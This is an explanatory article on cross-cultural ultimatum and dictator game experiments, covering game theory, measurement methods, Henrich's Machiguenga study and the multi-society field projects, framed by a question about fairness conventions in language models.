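# How fairness norms vary across cultures in ultimatum and dictator games, and what this implies for language models

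## What are the ultimatum and dictator games, and what do they measure?

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are short experiments in which one person divides a sum of money with another. Economists and psychologists use them to study bargaining and fairness, and anthropologists have taken them to villages and herding camps to test whether people everywhere divide money the same way. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, and thousands more have followed. The results bear on a recent claim that language models, the programs behind chatbots, inherit one common fairness convention because developers train them on human data. A model can inherit a common convention only if people have one, and much of the evidence on whether they do comes from these two games.

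### The rules

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money, called the stake, to a responder, who knows both the offer and the size of the stake. Suppose the stake is 100 and the proposer offers 30. If the responder accepts, they get 30 and the proposer keeps 70. If they refuse, neither player gets anything. The dictator game is the same, except that the second player cannot refuse.

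Players usually do not know who their partner is, play together only once, and take home real money. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describes field experiments in which the stake was worth at least a day's local wage.

The ultimatum game differs from most experiments on cooperation because refusing an offer destroys money. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives something up may be trying to increase the total payoff. A responder who turns down 30 out of 100 can't have that motive, since refusing leaves both players with nothing. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, give this difference as one reason for the game's influence on economics.

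### What players who care only about money would do

If both players want as much money as possible and each knows this about the other, we can predict their choices by working backward from the responder's decision. Refusing pays the responder 0, so he accepts any positive offer. The proposer can foresee this, so she makes the smallest positive offer. If the money comes in whole units, she offers 1 of the 100 and keeps 99. In Henrich's (2000) example, with $20 in one-dollar units, the proposer offers $1 and keeps $19. (The responder loses nothing by accepting or refusing an offer of 0, so a proposer confident that he would accept might offer that instead.) In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, so the predicted offer is 0.

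The argument depends on ruling out threats. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the responder accepts offers of 40 or more and refuses anything less. The proposer then does best by offering exactly 40, because a higher offer gives away more than necessary and a lower one leaves her with nothing. The responder can't do better by changing his rule, since he gets 40 and refusing would give him 0. The 60/40 split is therefore an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to any threshold *t* from 0 to 100. The rule "accept if *y* ≥ *t*" and the offer *y* = *t* form an equilibrium, so this test alone permits every possible division.

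Reinhard Selten's stricter requirement, subgame perfection, rules out nearly all of the ultimatum game's Nash equilibria. It requires a strategy to be the best one at every point the game could reach, including after offers that nobody makes. The rule "refuse less than 40" fails because a responder offered 39 would lose 39 by following it. A responder who wants only money therefore can't credibly threaten to refuse, and only the smallest offer remains an equilibrium. The threat becomes credible if he can commit to it in advance, or if he would rather have nothing than take a small share. His threshold then determines the division, but the theory doesn't predict what that threshold will be.

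Güth and Kocher find the popularity of the equal split less awkward for game theory than responders' refusals. An equal split is at least one of the game's equilibria, but no money-maximiser would turn down a positive offer in a game played only once.

### The student benchmark

University students, the subjects in nearly all the early experiments, do not play to maximise their money. According to Henrich and colleagues, their most common ultimatum offer is almost always 50% of the stake, and the mean is between 40% and 45%. Responders refuse offers of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, the most common offer is 0 and the mean is usually between 20% and 30%, though dictator game results vary more between experiments.

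In the 1982 experiment, 7 of 21 proposers offered half and the mean offer was 37%, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. When the subjects played again a week later, the mean offer fell to 32% and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40%, with 16% of offers refused.

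Larger stakes change this pattern less than one might expect. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which it held with stakes of up to three months' income, and in the United States some responders still refused 20% of a $400 stake. But in the pooled data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, larger stakes were associated with somewhat smaller offered shares and with fewer refusals.

Published summaries agree more about offers than about refusals. Güth and Kocher write that acceptance rates "approach zero quite quickly" below 20%, whereas Henrich and colleagues say that responders accept about half of 20% offers. Both can be right only if acceptance falls steeply just below 20%. Students seldom make such low offers, so there is little data on them, and experimenters have had to look for another way to find out what responders would do.

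### Two ways of asking the responder

Under the direct-response method, the responder hears the actual offer and then accepts or refuses it. Each answer reveals little about the responder's minimum acceptable offer, the lowest share he would take. Accepting 40 shows only that his minimum is 40 or less, and refusing 20 shows only that it is higher than 20. When nearly all proposers offer between 40 and 50, nearly all responders accept, and their minimums could be almost anything below that. Among the Aché of Paraguay, for instance, responders refused none of 51 offers, but only two of those offers were at or below 20% of the stake. The Aché might therefore accept any offer, or they might refuse 10%. A few fieldworkers tried to get around this problem by presenting responders with made-up low offers, a practice that experimental economists generally forbid.

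The strategy method avoids the deception. The responder accepts or refuses every possible offer, say 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, before learning the actual one, and the answer to that offer is binding. Selten proposed the original version in 1967. The method also produces more data. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) gives an example from a different two-person game, in which only 5 of 66 first movers passed the decision to their partner. Direct response would have produced 5 observations of what partners do, while the strategy method produced 66. In the ultimatum game, the full list of answers also shows whether someone refuses very generous offers. Experimenters who ask only for the minimum acceptable offer miss this, because they assume that anyone who accepts 40 also accepts 70.

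Under the strategy method, responders say which possible offers they would accept before they see the real one. In standard theory this should not change their answers, but a responder considering hypothetical offers may be calmer than one who has just received an insulting one. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the strategy method with direct responses, from many kinds of game. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed one, and nine were mixed. However, people punished less under the strategy method in all five studies that allowed a comparison of punishment. In one of these, an ultimatum experiment, no responder accepted 2 out of 10 when the offer was real, but 39% did under the strategy method.

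Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found the reverse. They randomly assigned 78 online responders to one method or the other, with a stake of 50 cents, and those who answered a real offer accepted about 20 percentage points more often. In a laboratory experiment with 418 subjects and a stake of one euro, the gap was 18 points after controlling for offer size. They also found a 20-point gap in their review of earlier ultimatum experiments. Their finding probably deserves more weight for the ultimatum game, since Oosterbeek and colleagues also found responders less willing to accept under the strategy method, and only two of the five punishment studies that Brandts and Charness counted used ultimatum games. However, the tiny stakes in Chen and Schonger's experiments are a reason for caution.

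The measured minimum acceptable offer also depends partly on how researchers ask for it. In a $10 ultimatum game that Brandts and Charness describe, responders who had to name the smallest amount they would take gave a mean of $4.00, while those who worked through a series of specific offers had a mean minimum of $2.33. Refusal rates from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. This affects the cross-cultural evidence, because the first round of coordinated field experiments relied mainly on direct response and the second used the strategy method.

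### Four explanations of an offer of 40

Suppose a proposer offers 40 out of 100. The experimenter can't tell from the offer alone why she made it, because there are at least four possible explanations.

The proposer may have a fairness preference, meaning that she wants a certain division for its own sake. Perhaps she dislikes unequal payoffs, but not enough to give up a full half. If this is her motive, she should give something even when nobody can refuse and nobody will ever know.

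A player who gives her partner 40 out of 100 may be following a fairness norm, a group's shared expectation about which division is proper. She might prefer to keep 90, but give 40 because people where she lives believe that anyone who comes into money owes a partner about 40% of it. Such norms depend on the situation. Students split the stake equally when they get it for nothing, like "manna from heaven", as Güth and Kocher put it. But when Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned off the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much as responders, hardly anyone split the stake equally, and responders' shares clustered around a third.

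Or 40 may be a fairness convention, a division that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Proposers in her town offer 40 because responders refuse lower offers, and responders refuse lower offers because everyone offers 40. This is one of the many equilibria derived above, and the next town could have settled on 25. People can follow the convention without thinking 40 is just, as drivers can keep to the left without thinking it a matter of justice. But the convention works only if responders would really refuse lower offers, so it probably depends on some resentment at getting less than the usual share.

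The remaining explanation is that she cares only about money and believes the other player may refuse a low offer. In an example from Henrich and colleagues, she is sure that an offer of 40 out of 100 will be accepted, which leaves her 60. She thinks an offer of 10 has a two-in-three chance, so it also earns her 60 on average (90 × 2/3), but with a one-in-three chance of nothing. A proposer who dislikes risk offers 40, as does one who doesn't know the odds and doesn't want to test them. The belief is plausible, since Güth and Kocher report that offers of 40% to 50% earn student proposers the most, given how often responders refuse.

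The dictator game helps separate fear of rejection from other motives for giving, because the recipient cannot refuse the offer. Students' mean offers fall from 40–45% in the ultimatum game to 20–30% in the dictator game, which suggests that fear of rejection explains only part of what they offer. Ensminger and Henrich, in *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*, call the dictator game "the closest thing we have to a pure measure of fairness". That is about right, but the measure is still not very pure. A student who gives away 25% may enjoy giving or may feel that a decent person is supposed to give something, and we can't tell from the amount whether a preference or a norm is behind it. Güth and Kocher raise a separate objection to comparing the two games. An ultimatum proposer learns how the responder reacted, while the recipient in most dictator experiments has no way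 to react. Switching games therefore removes both the power to reject the offer and the chance to respond to it. Güth and Kocher would prefer a version in which the recipient can turn down his own share and the proposer is told, without losing any of her own.

Rejections are also hard to interpret. A responder who rejects an offer of 20 gives up that money to leave the proposer with nothing, and cannot expect to earn it back in an anonymous game played once. Ensminger and Henrich interpret this as a willingness to pay to punish an unfair offer, which benefits whoever deals with that proposer next. But a responder who simply dislikes ending up with less than the other player would also reject the offer.

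Experiments with students alone could not show whether a sense of fairness is a human trait or a local one. By the time of the first field experiments, researchers had hundreds of results from dozens of countries, and the results were much alike. A 1991 comparison of students in four cities, for example, found only modest differences. People everywhere may share a sense of fairness, or students may resemble one another because they have grown up with money, schools and dealings with strangers. Henrich and colleagues also report that young children play more selfishly than adults and become more fair-minded until about age 22, but both learning from one's own society and ordinary maturation would produce that pattern. To tell the explanations apart, researchers had to test people who lived very differently. In the summer of 1995 Joseph Henrich, then a graduate student in anthropology, ran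 the ultimatum game in a Machiguenga village in the Peruvian Amazon, where offers were far lower than in any student group.

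## How did the Machiguenga and other small-scale societies play?

The Machiguenga live in the tropical forest of south-eastern Peru, where they hunt, fish, gather wild food and grow manioc, a starchy root, in gardens cleared by burning. Traditionally, each family lived alone or in a small hamlet of relatives and moved every few years. Henrich, in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, describes a people with little hierarchy who shared mainly with kin and almost never cooperated beyond the family, except perhaps to poison fish. In the thirty years before his experiment, missionaries, markets and government schools had drawn most Machiguenga into villages of about 300 people. Some had begun to sell coffee and cocoa, or to work occasionally for logging and oil companies. But each family still produced what it needed, apart from goods such as machetes, salt and steel axes. The nearest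 town was at least eight hours away by river, and people almost never dealt with strangers except on trips there.

### The game in Camisea

Henrich worked in Camisea, a village of 260 people, about 70 of them adults. Splitting money with an anonymous partner was an unfamiliar task there, so he had to change the usual laboratory procedure to explain it. He first invited 12 men aged 18 to 30 to play "a fun game for money" and read them the rules from a simple script in Spanish, their second language. A bilingual schoolteacher then explained the rules again in Machiguenga. After that, each man came into Henrich's hut alone, heard the rules a third time and worked through practice questions. Henrich asked him the real question, with the pile of money in view, only after he had answered at least two correctly.

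Starting the next day, Henrich went around the village and played the same way with 30 more people, picked at random from his household survey. He turned away several who still could not answer the practice questions after half an hour or more. Players learned whether they were proposer or responder only after passing this test. They knew that their partner was another villager but not which one. The stake was 20 soles, about 2.3 days' pay at logging and oil company rates.

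The 21 Machiguenga proposers in the ultimatum game offered 26% of the stake on average. The most common offer was 15%, followed by 25%, and together these made up 72% of all offers. Ten offers were below 20%, and responders refused one of them, whereas students refuse about half of offers that low.

Machiguenga responders had trouble explaining why they accepted such low offers, but several told Henrich that they would always take any money, however much the proposer kept. They seemed to feel unlucky to be responders rather than cheated. The few proposers who offered half said that half was "fair", yet when Henrich asked them whether other villagers would accept less, they answered "Yes, for sure." All of these proposers had spent more time than their neighbours with Westerners, especially North American missionaries, and Henrich suspects that they had picked up a Western idea of fairness.

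He also concludes that an offer of 15% seemed fair to most Machiguenga. The interviews better support a weaker claim, that hardly anyone expected more. A responder who accepts 15% because it is money may not think it is the proper share. Henrich and Smith (2004), in *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations*, report that only four of the 21 proposers mentioned fairness. So the Machiguenga may have had a fairness norm that allowed very unequal splits, or no norm for dividing a windfall with an anonymous villager. The spread of their offers fits the second explanation a little better, since people who share a norm should make similar offers.

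### The control in Los Angeles

The low offers may have been due more to the high stake, the long explanations, the smallness of the village or Henrich himself than to the Machiguenga. To test this, Henrich repeated the game with graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He set the stake at $160, about 2.3 days' pay for a student working as a reader. He recruited only from the anthropology department, another community of about 70 adults, and told the students that their partner belonged to it. He used the same script in English, with the same pattern of examples and practice questions, and the two groups had almost the same mean age (25.7 against 26.3).

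The 15 student proposers offered 48% on average, nearly all at or near half, and responders refused no offers. When Henrich asked about lower offers, most responders said they would refuse anything under about 25%, and a few said anything under half. According to Henrich and Smith, 60% of proposers said fairness had influenced them, about 53% mentioned the risk of refusal, and a third gave both reasons. Some thought most people would accept less than half but wanted to be certain of their $80. Two students said they would never offer more than half because that would be unfair to themselves.

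The 22-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, even with so few players. The standard deviation of the Machiguenga offers was 14 points, so the margin of error on their mean is about 6 points either way, and the students' margin is smaller still. The villagers' acquaintance with the experimenter cannot explain the gap either, because the students knew Henrich too. If anything, it gave the villagers a reason to look generous, since he was a visitor with useful things to give away, and people tend to give less when the experimenter cannot see who made which choice.

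Some differences between the Machiguenga and Los Angeles experiments remained. The schoolteacher helped Henrich in Camisea (a Machiguenga in Henrich's account, a mestizo in the later chapter with Smith), but Henrich worked alone in Los Angeles. Most villagers had also heard about the game before their turn, and 42 of the roughly 70 adults took part, so talk may have drawn later offers towards earlier ones. The Los Angeles players were students, and Henrich and Smith concede that anthropology students may care more about economic equality than other Americans do. But they cite a $100 ultimatum game in which employees of a Kansas City publishing company offered 46.5% on average. Students in Pittsburgh offered 45%. Machiguenga offers averaged about 20 points less than those of each American group.

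The results were similar in a second game, in which four players could each take money from a common fund. The experimenters then increased whatever was left by half and shared it equally among the players. The Machiguenga left 22% of what they could have taken, while University of Michigan students, who played by the same rules with the same researchers, left 43%. About a quarter of the students took nothing, but no Machiguenga did.

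Henrich also compared his results with those of an earlier experiment in Jerusalem, where students offered 36% on average and responders refused a third of all offers, including five of the seven below 20%. The Jerusalem students' offers were closer to those of the Machiguenga than to those of the Los Angeles students, but no group in the comparison differed more from the Machiguenga in how it treated low offers.

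### Fifteen societies

Henrich and colleagues, who date the finding to 1996, recall that economists and anthropologists wondered whether the "Machiguenga outlier" came from the unusual circumstances of the experiment or from a real difference in behaviour. In November 1997 a research network of the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, brought 12 field researchers (ten anthropologists, an economist and a psychologist) to Los Angeles for three days to work with a group of behavioural economists. Together they redesigned the laboratory games for remote places and for people who could not read. Two years later, after the fieldwork, they met again to compare results.

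This first round covered 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, meaning communities organised mainly by kin, village or clan. Three lived by foraging, six by slash-and-burn gardening, four by herding and two by farming small plots. The researchers chose some because they resembled the Machiguenga and might repeat the result, and others for variety. A typical settlement of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, had 75 people, whereas Lamalera, a whaling community on an Indonesian island, had more than 1,200. Because the 15 were not a random sample, the range of their offers does not show how common each kind of behaviour is among the world's small societies.

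The ultimatum game was the only game that the researchers ran everywhere, with 564 pairs in all. As in the laboratory, players were anonymous and played once. The stake ranged from about a day's wage to eight days' wages among herders in Mongolia and ten in Lamalera. The researchers generally tested whether people understood the game before letting them play, although procedures varied somewhat between sites. Henrich and colleagues give these results for 12 of the groups, in order of mean offer:

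| Group | Livelihood and country | Pairs | Mean offer | Most common offer(s) | Refusals | Refusals of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Whale hunters, Indonesia | 19 | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) | 3 of 8 (invented offers) |
| Aché | Gardeners and foragers, Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Shona (resettled) | Farmers, Zimbabwe | 86 | 45% | 50% | 6 of 86 | 4 of 7 |
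| Orma | Herders, Kenya | 56 | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 | none made |
| Au | Foragers and gardeners, Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Achuar | Gardeners, Ecuador | 14 | 43% | 50% | 2 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
| Gnau | Foragers and gardeners, Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane | Gardeners, Bolivia | 70 | 37% | 50%, 30% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Mapuche | Small farmers, Chile | 31 | 34% | 50%, 33% | 2 of 31 | 2 of 12 |
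| Hadza | Foragers, Tanzania | 55 | 33% | 20%, 50% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga | Gardeners, Peru | 21 | 26% | 15%, 25% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua | Gardeners, Ecuador | 15 | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The refusals from Lamalera are not comparable with the rest because the anthropologist Michael Alvard showed responders 20 invented offers, ranging from 10% to 50%, instead of the real ones. He ran the game with packs of cigarettes so that it would not look like gambling. The Quichua and the Achuar share a community, Conambo, where the researcher John Patton paired them at random, so each group's row includes refusals of offers from both groups.

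Henrich and colleagues give the range of mean offers as 26% to 58% in their text but 25% to 57% in their table. The text's range probably comes from *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, which reported mean offers of 26% for the Machiguenga, the lowest, 27% for the Quichua and 58% for Lamalera. *Overview and Synthesis* (2004), also by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, already gave the range as 25% to 57%.

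The 2001 paper also gives 51% for the Aché, and it records two refusals by the Quichua and none by the Achuar, while the later table has these reversed. Both versions count 29 offers in Conambo, so the researchers may at first have sorted some refusals by the proposer's group. The later table lists 40% as the most common Aché offer, chosen by 22% of proposers. This is probably a misprint, because the text has 79% of Aché proposers offering either 40% or half. The 2001 paper lists half and 40% as the two modes, which together made up 75% of offers. No group's mean offer changed by more than three percentage points between the two papers.

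### Low offers accepted, low offers refused

Like the Machiguenga, the Quichua of Conambo and the Tsimane made low offers and accepted them. The Quichua offered 25% on average. Quichua responders received offers at or below 30% in 57% of cases, and they accepted all of them. Among the Tsimane, who also live in small communities along a river, 47% of offers were at or below 30%, and nobody refused any of the 70 offers.

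The Hadza also made low offers, but they often refused them. They turned down 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less, and 24% of offers overall. These refusals suggest that the Hadza did not share the Machiguenga's indifference to unequal splits, a difference that their offers alone would not show.

The Aché had lived entirely by foraging until about thirty years before the experiment. Nearly all of their proposers offered 40% or more, 16% offered more than half, and responders refused nothing. Because low offers were rare, these results are only weak evidence that proposers were generous without any threat of refusal. The 2001 paper lists eight low offers to the Aché, all accepted, while the later table lists two. The difference probably comes from a few low offers that the experimenters made up. Eight acceptances are still few, but they make it less likely that Aché responders were willing to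 refuse low offers and rarely received any.

In most groups that refused any offers, responders refused low offers more often than high ones. But the Au and the Gnau refused hyper-fair offers, those above half the stake, about as often as low ones.

Responders may also accept offers they consider unfair. Henrich and Smith ran the game with the Mapuche, who farm wheat in southern Chile, under almost the same procedure as in Camisea. The mean offer was 34%, and offers ranged from 5% to 65%, with peaks at 15%, 33% and 50%. Mapuche responders, like the Machiguenga, accepted nearly everything, including 10 of the 12 offers of 20% or less. But they thought the low offers were unfair, said the proposer should have given more, and often reflected for a long time before taking the money. Although the two peoples rarely refused offers, most Mapuche responders seem to have had a fairness norm that they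 would not give up money to enforce, while there is little sign of such a norm among the Machiguenga.

Mapuche proposers seem to have worried about refusals, although refusals were rare. Of the eleven who could explain their offers, ten said they had feared a refusal. Four Mapuche offered more than half to be certain of acceptance.

Conambo offers perhaps the cleanest comparison in this round of studies. The Quichua and the Achuar often intermarry, and Patton ran the games with both groups himself, using the same instructions. He paired players at random across the two groups, so every proposer faced the same mix of responders. Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%. A difference in the actual chance of refusal cannot explain that gap, though different beliefs about that chance might. The weakness is the small sample, with 14 proposers in one group and 15 in the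 other.

### What the researchers concluded

Henrich and colleagues draw two main conclusions from these figures. The first is that no society behaved as it would if everyone cared only about money and expected the same of others. In no group did proposers commonly offer the smallest possible amount. In most groups where the researchers could estimate it, proposers also gave more than the income-maximising offer, the one that would have earned them the most on average given how often responders refused. The Hadza and the Sangu, a group of Tanzanian farmers, came closest to that offer.

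Responders came closer than proposers to the textbook prediction that people care only about money. In about half of the societies they accepted almost every offer, which students generally do not do. For some of these groups this is weak evidence that they would accept low offers, because nearly all the offers were close to half. But the Machiguenga, the Quichua and the Tsimane accepted almost every offer even though many were low.

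For the Machiguenga, the evidence against pure self-interest comes mostly from the proposers, and it is not overwhelming. Henrich found that responders accepted nine in ten low offers. At that rate, a proposer who offered 15 out of 100 would have kept about 76 on average, while one who offered 26 and was sure of acceptance would have kept 74. The larger offer cost almost nothing, so a villager who cared only about money but was unsure of his neighbours might have made it too. The few people who offered half, knowing that others would accept less, are harder to explain this way.

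Second, behaviour varies far more among these societies than among students. Mean offers in the 15 societies ranged from 25% to 57%, and the most common offer ranged from 15% to 50%, the usual choice among students. Student groups usually offer 40% to 45% on average. The Jerusalem students offered less, at 36%, but no student group in these comparisons came near 25% or 57%.

The samples were small, averaging 38 pairs per society. The researchers point out that the 1991 comparison of students in four cities had 27 to 30 pairs in each, and that the smaller samples in the field did not produce more extreme mean offers. This is a good defence of the broad range of offers, but not of the order of the groups in the middle of the table. The two groups of herders in Mongolia had only 10 pairs each, and if offers there varied as much as they did in Camisea, each mean could be off by 10 points. According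 to Henrich and Smith, the difference between the Machiguenga and the Mapuche, 26% against 34%, was not statistically significant at the usual level.

The evidence on refusals is weaker, because several groups made few low offers. The Orma made no offers of 20% or less, and the Au made one. The Hadza refused nine of 21 low offers and the Machiguenga one of ten, but even this difference could be due to chance. If the two peoples were equally ready to refuse, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 7% of the time. Adding the Quichua and the Tsimane to the Machiguenga lowers that probability to below 1%, but combining groups after seeing how they played overstates the strength of the evidence.

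Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that a few more or fewer refusals would have changed their estimates of the income-maximising offer considerably, and that the field needs better ways to find out which offers people will refuse. They planned to measure this directly in the second round, which was already under way.

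## Did the differences hold under a single protocol?

The first-round researchers had not all run the same experiment. At the Los Angeles meeting, many wanted a standard procedure, but most of the proposed rules looked impractical to at least one fieldworker, so the group settled for guidelines. Ensminger and Henrich write that "in hindsight, this was a mistake," although they think it was probably necessary to get the project started. When the full results appeared in 2005, much of the debate was about whether the societies differed or only the experiments did.

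### What varied in the first round, and the reply

Researchers differed in whether they told players that the money was for the pair or for the proposer, and in whether they explained the game to a group first or only to individuals. Some gathered everyone in one place, while others went from house to house, sometimes over several weeks. In seven of the fifteen societies, players received a fee for turning up. Responders in Mongolia, in Lamalera and among the Aché saw some invented offers. Women made up about half the players at most sites, but only 19% among the Machiguenga and 13% among the Mapuche.

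Two researchers also presented the game in familiar terms. Kim Hill compared it, for the Aché, to how they share the fat of game animals. John Patton invited people in Conambo to a *minga*, the local call to communal work such as clearing a field. Either could have made players think of sharing before they played, and the Aché made the second-highest offers of the 15 societies.

Henrich and colleagues gave three replies. First, offers did not vary consistently with procedure. The seven societies with a show-up fee offered 40% on average, and the eight without one offered 38%. Comparing societies where the money was for the proposer with those where it was for the pair gave the same two averages. This check is weaker for the Aché comparison with meat and the Lamalera cigarettes, because only one site used each.

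Their second reply is that these variations have small effects where anyone has tested them. Henrich explained the game both to a group and to individuals in Camisea and found no difference. Letting students play repeatedly moves their offers by only one or two points. Describing the proposer as a monopolist setting a price moves them by about 10, compared with a gap of 22 points between the Machiguenga and the Los Angeles students. Students also offer less when they have won the role of proposer in a quiz, but a fieldworker could not have added a quiz by accident. However, nearly all these tests used students, and a detail that makes no difference to a student might matter to someone who has never seen an experiment.

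The third reply is more persuasive. The same researcher, using the same procedure, often got different results from different groups, as Henrich did from the Machiguenga, the Mapuche and the Los Angeles students, and Patton did from the Quichua and the Achuar. But David Tracer found little difference between the Au and the Gnau in Papua New Guinea, and Francisco Gil-White found little between two groups of herders in Mongolia. The two groups in each of these pairs live in much the same way, which could explain their similar results without any influence from the researcher.

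Henrich and colleagues also checked whether researchers who had spent longer in the field got higher offers, and found no consistent pattern. But they concede that differences between experimenters and procedures may have caused some of the variation. Procedure seems unlikely to explain the whole range of offers, but many of the gaps in the middle of the range are no larger than the effect of the monopolist wording, so procedure could explain those.

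### One script for fifteen sites

Ensminger and Henrich organised the second round to answer such criticisms. Ensminger tested an early protocol among the Orma in Kenya and in rural Missouri, and in 2002 the team met at the California Institute of Technology to agree on a final version. Most of the fieldwork followed in 2003 and 2004. The data covered 15 populations, which were more varied than in the first round. They included foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya, hunters and fishers in Siberia, wage workers in Accra, Ghana, and two American groups, students at Emory University and adults in Missouri. The Hadza, the Tsimane and the Au had also taken part in the first round.

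Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009), in *Homo Æqualis*, describe the procedure. Outside the student group, researchers invited adults at random from each community, and few stayed away. The stake was about one day's local wage, in ten equal coins or notes, so proposers could offer only multiples of 10%. Everyone received a show-up fee of about a fifth of a day's wage. The team wrote the instructions in neutral English and had them translated into each local language. Independent translators then translated them back into English so the team could check for changes in meaning.

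A researcher began each session by reading the rules to the whole group and acting out examples with real money. Monitors stopped people from discussing the game and kept those who had played away from those who were waiting. Each player then came in alone and heard the rules again. *Supporting Online Material for Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), the supplement to the team's paper in *Science*, reports that players had to say correctly what everyone would receive in two test cases in a row. Anyone who could not do the sums could move the money into piles and count it. Players learned their role only after passing.

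The researchers used the strategy method in the ultimatum game, with 11 possible offers from 0 to 100%. While the responder answered, a slip of paper with the real offer lay face down on the table.

Players played the dictator game first and then, except in Missouri, kept the same role in the ultimatum game with a new partner. This order may have made offers in the two games more similar, since a proposer who has just given 30% may see little reason to change. The third game, described below, took place in separate sessions, usually weeks later and mostly with new people.

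Some differences in procedure remained. Sessions ranged from 6 to 90 people, because in a small village the only way to stop players from talking to future players was to bring everyone together at once. Barr and colleagues found that controlling for session size did not remove the differences between societies. At the Missouri pilot site, responders gave only their minimum acceptable offer.

The researchers still knew each player's decision, which could have encouraged people to look generous. Carolyn Lesorogol and Ensminger tested this with a version of the dictator game in which even the researcher couldn't tell who gave what. Ensminger and Henrich report that the Orma and the Samburu, another group of Kenyan herders, gave just as much in this version. Secrecy affected adults in Missouri more, though less than it usually affects American students. The test covered only one game at three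 sites, but it makes the researcher's presence a less likely explanation for generous offers in Africa.

### How offers and thresholds compared

Barr and colleagues report these averages, as percentages of the stake, for nine of the 15 populations:

| Group | Livelihood and country | Mean dictator offer | Mean ultimatum offer | Mean minimum acceptable offer | Mean maximum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
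| Hadza | Foragers, Tanzania | 26 | 26 | 25 | 100 |
| Tsimane | Gardeners and foragers, Bolivia | 26 | 27 | 7 | 100 |
| Emory | Students, United States | 32 | 41 | 21 | 100 |
| Gusii | Farmers and wage workers, Kenya | 33 | 40 | 38 | 100 |
| Maragoli | Farmers, Kenya | 35 | 25 | 30 | 100 |
| Sursurunga | Gardeners, Papua New Guinea | 41 | 51 | 37 | 83 |
| Au | Gardeners and foragers, Papua New Guinea | 41 | 44 | 20 | 93 |
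| Sanquianga | Fishers, Colombia | 47 | 48 | 12 | 88 |
| Rural Missouri | Farmers and wage workers, United States | 47 | 48 | 28 | not asked |

Offers still varied widely under the single protocol. Mean ultimatum offers ranged from 25% to 51%, compared with 25% to 57% in the first round, and mean dictator offers ranged from 26% to 47%. When Barr and colleagues pooled the offers from all three games and compared the societies two at a time, about half of the differences were statistically significant.

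The ranking of particular societies is less secure. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (*Science*, 2006), Henrich, McElreath and colleagues write that the results for the Au, the Hadza and the Tsimane largely replicated the earlier ones. The Au's mean ultimatum offer was 43% in the first round and 44% in the second. Refusals were also similar, with the Tsimane again refusing almost nothing and the Hadza again refusing often. But the Tsimane offer fell from 37% to 27%, and the Hadza offer from 33% to 26%. In the dictator game, the Tsimane gave 32% and the Hadza 20% in the first round, while both gave 26% in the second. The new protocol may have caused these shifts, or the people may have changed, but either way a ten-point gap between two societies in one round may not appear in the next.

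The main gain from the second round is a measure of the lowest offers responders would accept. Tsimane responders would accept 7% on average, while Gusii responders required 38%. Proposers' offers would not have revealed this difference, because groups that offer more do not always require more. Sanquianga proposers offered nearly half, yet Sanquianga responders would accept 12%.

Some averages depend on how researchers count unusual answers. Barr and colleagues took every answer literally, including those of four Sursurunga who would accept nothing less than the whole stake and three Hadza who wanted at least 70%. The *Science* paper counted only thresholds between 0 and 50%, which lowers the Sursurunga average from 37% to 24% and the Hadza average from 25% to 17%. The Gusii and Tsimane averages are the same under both methods. The maximum acceptable offer is below 100% in groups where some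 responders refused very generous offers, which happened most often among the Sursurunga.

To see how well offers matched responders' acceptance thresholds, Barr and colleagues paired every proposer in a society with every responder and counted the refusals. Responders refused in 0.3% of the Tsimane pairings, 15% of the Gusii pairings and 51% of the Maragoli pairings. Maragoli proposers offered 10 points less in the ultimatum game than they had just given in the dictator game, even though responders could now refuse. Most of those who cut their offers earned nothing from the ultimatum game.

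The researcher who ran the Maragoli sessions reported that they were very long and some people were angry by the time the ultimatum game began. Barr and colleagues think this may have impaired the players' judgement. They also mention a severe drought the year before and the effects of AIDS, which had left almost 30% of the people sampled widowed. The Maragoli heard the same script as everyone else, but a shared protocol did not guarantee that every group played under similar conditions.

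### Punishing on someone else's behalf

A responder who refuses a low offer may be defending a norm or may be angry at being treated badly. The third-party punishment game separates these motives by letting someone who has lost nothing punish the first player. The first player divides a stake with the second, as in the dictator game. A third player receives half as much as the stake and can spend a fifth of that money to have the first player fined 30% of the stake.

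In the *Science* paper's $100 example, the first player gives $10 and keeps $90. If the third player does nothing, the three end up with $90, $10 and $50. If the third player pays to fine the first player, they end up with $60, $10 and $40. The second player gains nothing from the punishment, and a third player who cared only about money would never pay for it. Third players decided on all 11 possible offers before learning the real one, as second players did in the ultimatum game.

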